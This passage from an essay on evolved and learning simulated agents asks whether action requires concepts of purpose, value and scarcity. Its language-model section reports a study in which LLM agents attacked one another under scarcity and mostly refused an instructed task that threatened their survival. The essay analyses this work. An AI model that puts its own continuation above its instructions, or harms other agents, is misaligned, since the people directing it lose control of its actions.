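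where B is the level of one battery and α is an evolved number between 0 and 1. Suppose a link steers the agent away from traps with a strength of 0.4, and α is 0.5. At a full charge of 200 the strength is 0.6, and at a charge of 20 it is 0.24, so the agent would take more risks when it was running low.

Seth's agents took more risks when their batteries were low. When a trap suddenly appeared between an agent and its food, agents with well-charged batteries usually steered round it, while agents with less charge more often ran into it. In another test, an agent placed between three food items and three water items collected all the food and then all the water. An agent heading for water made a small detour for food but ignored food farther off its path.

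Nothing in the agent lists the possible actions or compares their scores, though an observer would naturally say that it was setting priorities. Seth could not identify a set of links for getting food, because the links from the food, water and trap sensors all depended on both batteries. *Selective attention enables action selection* reports a similar result in robots evolved to forage for energy, which learned to choose between conflicting actions without any internal mechanism specialised for choosing.

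If Seth's agent acts, it is a good counterexample to the claim that an agent must compare its options, but a poor one to the claim that an agent needs information about its means, because the battery levels affect every link.

### Names in the program

The first way simulations mislead is through the names programmers choose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, complained about programs with parts called "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he advised researchers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

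*Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that explains the behaviour of a simulated agent that has learned from rewards to go to bed when tired. The program already has an explanation of an earlier case, in which an agent went to a fire because the agent was cold and the fire was warm. It matches the bed with the fire and tiredness with cold, and produces the explanation that the agent went to bed to satisfy a desire.

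The programmers had labelled tiredness and cold as desires. If they consistently replaced every name with a code, the program could still find the same match, because it uses the structure of the two cases and the categories of their parts. But its output would be something like "G12 because of G7", and few readers would take that for an insight into tiredness. The desires are also in the program that explains the behaviour, and Stacy and colleagues accept that the agent itself may have no idea why it behaves as it does.

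Economists have a similar habit. *Models of Human Action*, a working paper that recommends agent-based models, calls the programs in them "artificial actors". The term is convenient, but a follower of Mises would dispute that a program that bids at random is an actor.

McDermott's advice also applies to missing labels. A program with no variable called GOAL may still represent a goal, as did the agent that learned to plan its moves in Sokoban. To establish that an agent lacks a concept, a researcher has to examine what the agent's states do, whatever they are called.

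### Populations with and without an inherited evaluation

The best-known simulation of inherited values is in Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Its agents live among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each has two small neural networks. The *action network* turns what the agent senses into a move. The *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its present situation is. The agent inherits both networks, but only the action network changes during its life. The agent becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the number rises afterwards, and less likely if the number falls.

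Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they published no statistical tests and gave too few details for anyone to repeat the experiment exactly. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment and ran each version 4,000 times. A run ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

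| Population | Do agents inherit their networks? | Do they learn from the evaluation? | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | Yes | Yes | 1,075 |
| Learning only | No | Yes | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks | No | No | 905 |
| Random walk | No networks | No | 864 |
| Evolution only | Yes | No | 837 |

Populations that learned from an evaluation clearly did better, but the table supports *inherited* values less than one might expect. Agents in the learning-only populations did not inherit an evaluation network, so selection could not have improved it. These populations still lasted nearly as long as those with both learning and inherited evaluation networks.

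Learning from an evaluation that selection has never tested may help simply because it keeps an agent's behaviour changing. In this world, an agent that keeps walking into a wall dies after ten collisions. An agent whose behaviour keeps changing is less likely to get stuck, even if the changes are arbitrary. To check this, an experimenter could add a population that learns from a number drawn at random at every step. If it also survived for about 1,000 steps, the benefit would come from variety in behaviour rather than from evaluation.

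The poor result for evolution alone is also hard to interpret. Agents that relied only on evolution died out sooner than agents that wandered at random, but this does not show that evolution is useless in general. It may have had too few generations to improve the agents.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules. With learning and evolution, these populations lasted 1,277 steps on average, 202 more than the neural ones. So how an agent turned what it sensed into moves made more difference than whether it inherited its evaluation.

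### Scoring options in three small worlds

In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) made a cleaner comparison using three artificial worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Each state had a value of −1, 0 or 1 that affected an agent's chances of reproducing, but the agents never received these values. In the *count-flip* world, for example, a state is a row of four ones and zeros, and each action flips one of them. Rows with two ones are good, and rows with three or four are bad.

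The study compared several kinds of evolved agent. One mapped the state directly to an action. Another did the same but also had an inherited evaluation network and learned from it. A third scored every action and took the highest-scoring one, and a fourth predicted the state each action would lead to and scored that state. The table gives the average value per action after 200 generations, over ten runs.

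| Agent | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes directly from state to action | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Does the same, but learns from an inherited evaluation | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Scores each action, without learning | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Predicts and scores the next state, without learning | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Scoring the actions helped agents significantly in two of the three worlds. Batali and Grundy explain that an agent that does this only needs to get the order of the scores right, because the rule for choosing the highest-scoring action is already built in. Agents that went directly from state to action did worse, but they still learned or evolved to choose well above chance. This is evidence that valuation helps but is not necessary.

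Learning from an inherited evaluation made a significant difference only in *small-world*. In that world, the value of a state follows a simple pattern that repeats every four states, while the best action in each state is harder to work out. A good evaluation could evolve, and each agent could use it to learn what to do. In the other two worlds, a good evaluation was harder to evolve, and agents also lost points while learning.

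The agents that predicted and scored the next state did worst, although they had both a world model and a valuation. Batali and Grundy suggest that these agents evolved more slowly because they had about 35 percent more connection strengths. Their poor performance doesn't show that a world model makes good action impossible, just as an agent's failure without a world model doesn't show that one is necessary.

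Their most interesting result may be that, in a longer run in small-world, agents of generation 400 did better before any learning than agents of generation 20 had done after 100 rounds of it. Selection had made the learned behaviour innate. An inherited evaluation can therefore be important for acquiring a skill but much less important for using it.

Batali and Grundy call the evaluation network a "motivation system", and McDermott's test is useful here too. In count-flip, the correlation between the network's output and the real value of a state levelled off at about 0.25 for agents that learned from it for 100 rounds. "Motivation" is a strong word for a network whose output tracks value so weakly. Batali and Grundy themselves say that cognitive terms can apply to such simple models only as metaphors.

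### Values and limits supplied by the modeller

The second way in which simulations mislead is that X may be missing from the agent but present in the world around it. Seth's agents contain no score for success, but the program that bred them did. At every step, it gave an agent

(food battery + water battery) / 400

points, and agents with more points had more offspring. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* finds the same pattern in other simulations of this kind. The agents share an overall objective, usually staying alive, and that objective guides the competition between their possible actions without any part of the agent making an explicit decision. The mountain car that expected to reach the top also owed its success partly to a landscape its designers had shaped.

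Seth's agent is still a counterexample to the claim that an agent must *represent* what is valuable, because the scoring rule is not inside the agent. But the study is no evidence against the weaker claim that a value must be present somewhere, either in the agent or in the process that made it.

A study by Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) illustrates how much a modeller's choice of rewards can affect agents' behaviour. Their agents evolved and also learned during their lives from a reward based on energy. Mating earned them no energy, and they lost interest in it. The researchers then added a reward for mating, and the population survived. Someone who saw only the final version might wrongly think that the agents' interest in mating had emerged from the struggle for survival.

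The modeller also sets the limits. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's world, an agent can hold 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 for each move, so it starves after about 333 moves without food. Reproducing uses 50 units. These rules make energy scarce for every agent, including those that walk at random. An economist who looked only at the survivors might therefore credit the agents with thrift that the rules had imposed.

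To find out whether scarcity is necessary for action or just common in simulations, a modeller would have to build a simulation without it. For instance, agents with unlimited energy and no deadline could look for a hidden object. If they still searched efficiently, Mises's followers could reply that the agents face scarcity because each can be in only one place at a time. That reply is correct, but it makes scarcity a feature of having a body, so no simulation of a moving agent could count against the claim that action requires scarcity.

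### Denying that the agent acts

A critic can also accept that a simulated agent lacks the concepts of purpose, value and scarcity but deny that it acts. Froese and Di Paolo distinguish *behavioural* autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from *constitutive* autonomy, which concerns whether it produces and maintains itself. They concede that their evolved model fails the constitutive test. Seth's agent fails it too, since only a rule in the program makes it die when both batteries are empty.

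This kind of objection is fair if the critic has an independent reason for the stricter standard, but not if the only reason for denying that Seth's agent acts is that it lacks X. In that case, no simulation could count against the claim that acting requires X, because every apparent counterexample would be disqualified in advance. The critic should therefore say, before anyone runs the simulation, what an agent would have to do to count as acting.

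*Projective simulation*, a design for a learning agent, has been central to this dispute because some philosophers have offered it as a minimal case of agency. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) describes it playing a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the agent has to block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the agent has no information about which arrow goes with which move.

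The agent's memory is a network of *clips*, or remembered pieces of experience. An arrow activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and so on until a clip triggers a move. In the simplest version, each arrow has one connection to "left" and one to "right", both starting with a weight of 1, and the probability of a move is its share of the total weight. If each success adds 1 to the weight of the connection the agent used, the probability of the right move rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, to 3/4 after two, and to 9/10 after eight.

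Räz says that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions, but still counts it as an agent in a thin sense. Räz argues that an agent must control what it does, that control requires the mechanism behind the action to be the agent's own, and that a mechanism becomes the agent's own through learning.

In *Projective Simulation and the Taxonomy of Agency*, Homeyer and Lini describe the same design in richer terms. The agent can combine clips into episodes that never happened and run through them before it moves. Homeyer and Lini say it projects itself into possible futures, and they classify it as a "utility-based" agent, one that weighs possible outcomes.

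These authors agree about how the program works. Their descriptions differ partly because Räz starts from the basic version, while Homeyer and Lini emphasise the version that creates new clips. Words such as "projects itself" also account for some of the difference. A description without them would say that the agent takes a random walk through a network whose weights depend on past rewards. Such a walk could be part of imagining a future, but that claim needs an argument.

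If the basic version acts intentionally, then an agent can do so without representing its reasons. Räz does not claim this much, since the thin sense of agency includes behaviour that is not explicitly intentional. The model also cannot prove Räz's own claim that learning is *necessary* for agency, because it is only one example of an agent that learns. That claim has to rest on the argument about control. Räz also warns that some of the model's features may exist only because it is so simple.

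### Language-model agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple programs gather sugar on a grid. The models lost energy over time and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody told them to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models had an attack rate above 80 percent. In another test, the researchers told models to fetch a treasure. All of them obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third did when it led through lethal poison.

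These results show that a model may abandon its instructions when following them would end its run, which matters to anyone who wants to use such agents. They provide very little evidence about whether action requires the concepts of purpose, value and scarcity. A counterexample would have to be an agent that acts without those concepts. These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing about hunger, danger, rationing and revenge, so even if they act, we cannot say that they do so without the concepts.

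The results also cannot show that agents develop such concepts by themselves when they have to survive. The models may have had the concepts before the simulation began, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which characters who run out of food start to fight.

McDermott's problem takes a new form with language models. Renaming a variable from "energy" to "G0034" doesn't change what an ordinary program does, but a language model reads the names, so its behaviour may depend on them. To test this, an experimenter could describe the same world without words for energy, death or attack. A counter would fall by one each turn, certain squares would raise it, and an agent whose counter reached zero would get no more turns. If the models stopped attacking one another, the words would have been responsible for much of the behaviour. If they carried on, they would be responding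 to the structure of the situation, though a capable model might still recognise it as a survival game.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

A better experiment would use agents that have never seen human writing. It would also need tasks in which purpose, value and scarcity can vary separately. It could go like this:

1. Train agents from scratch in a simulated world. At the start of each episode, show them the goal, the value of each outcome and the size of their budget, then hide this information so that they have to remember it.
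2. Find the internal activity that carries each kind of information, and check that changing it changes what the agents do.
3. Remove one kind at a time, for example by replacing the activity with its average over many episodes.
4. Remove the same amount of unrelated activity from other copies of the agents, to make sure that any damage isn't just the result of interfering with a network.
5. See which abilities disappear.

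| Information removed | What the agent should lose | What it should still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The current goal | Going to a new target | Moving around without collisions |
| The value of each outcome | Giving up an outcome that has become worthless | Reaching a single target |
| The remaining budget | Saving charge for the more valuable task | Reaching targets when charge is plentiful |

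If an ability survives when the information is blocked, the agent did not need that information for it, unless it kept a second copy elsewhere. If the ability disappears, *this* agent needed the information, but another might not. The experimenters could therefore retrain the damaged agents while still blocking the information. An agent that recovered the ability would show that the information is not necessary. If none recovered, that would be some evidence that it is, and the evidence would be stronger if many different designs failed in the same way.

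The experiment could also test whether the agents have something closer to a concept of scarcity. Suppose they had to manage battery charge, water and time. If removing one internal state made them worse at managing all three, they would be using something general about limited means. If each resource had its own internal state, they could manage all three without anything like an idea of scarcity.

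An experimenter could easily test part of this on Seth's agent by letting the batteries run down as usual while keeping the battery level sent to the links fixed at 100. The agent should still avoid traps and find food, but it should no longer favour whichever resource it needs more.

Some studies come close to a removal test. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* describes Cyberslug, a virtual predator modelled on a sea slug. It normally learns to avoid noxious prey but eats them when it is hungry enough. Without satiation and learning to restrain it, Cyberslug eats large amounts of both noxious and harmless prey. But the researchers built these parts by hand, so the result mainly confirms that the parts work as intended.

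Batali and Grundy let evolved agents inherit the evaluation network as usual but set the action network at random at the start of each life, so that no agent could be born with useful habits. Agents that went directly from state to action did significantly worse, although their evaluations were about as accurate as before. Accurate evaluation did not make up for the missing habits, at least within 100 rounds of learning.

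The Sokoban study is closer still in one respect, because its agent had learned without human text and the researchers changed plans they had found inside it. But they did not remove the goal, which would be difficult in Sokoban because the target squares are always visible and the agent could look at them again.
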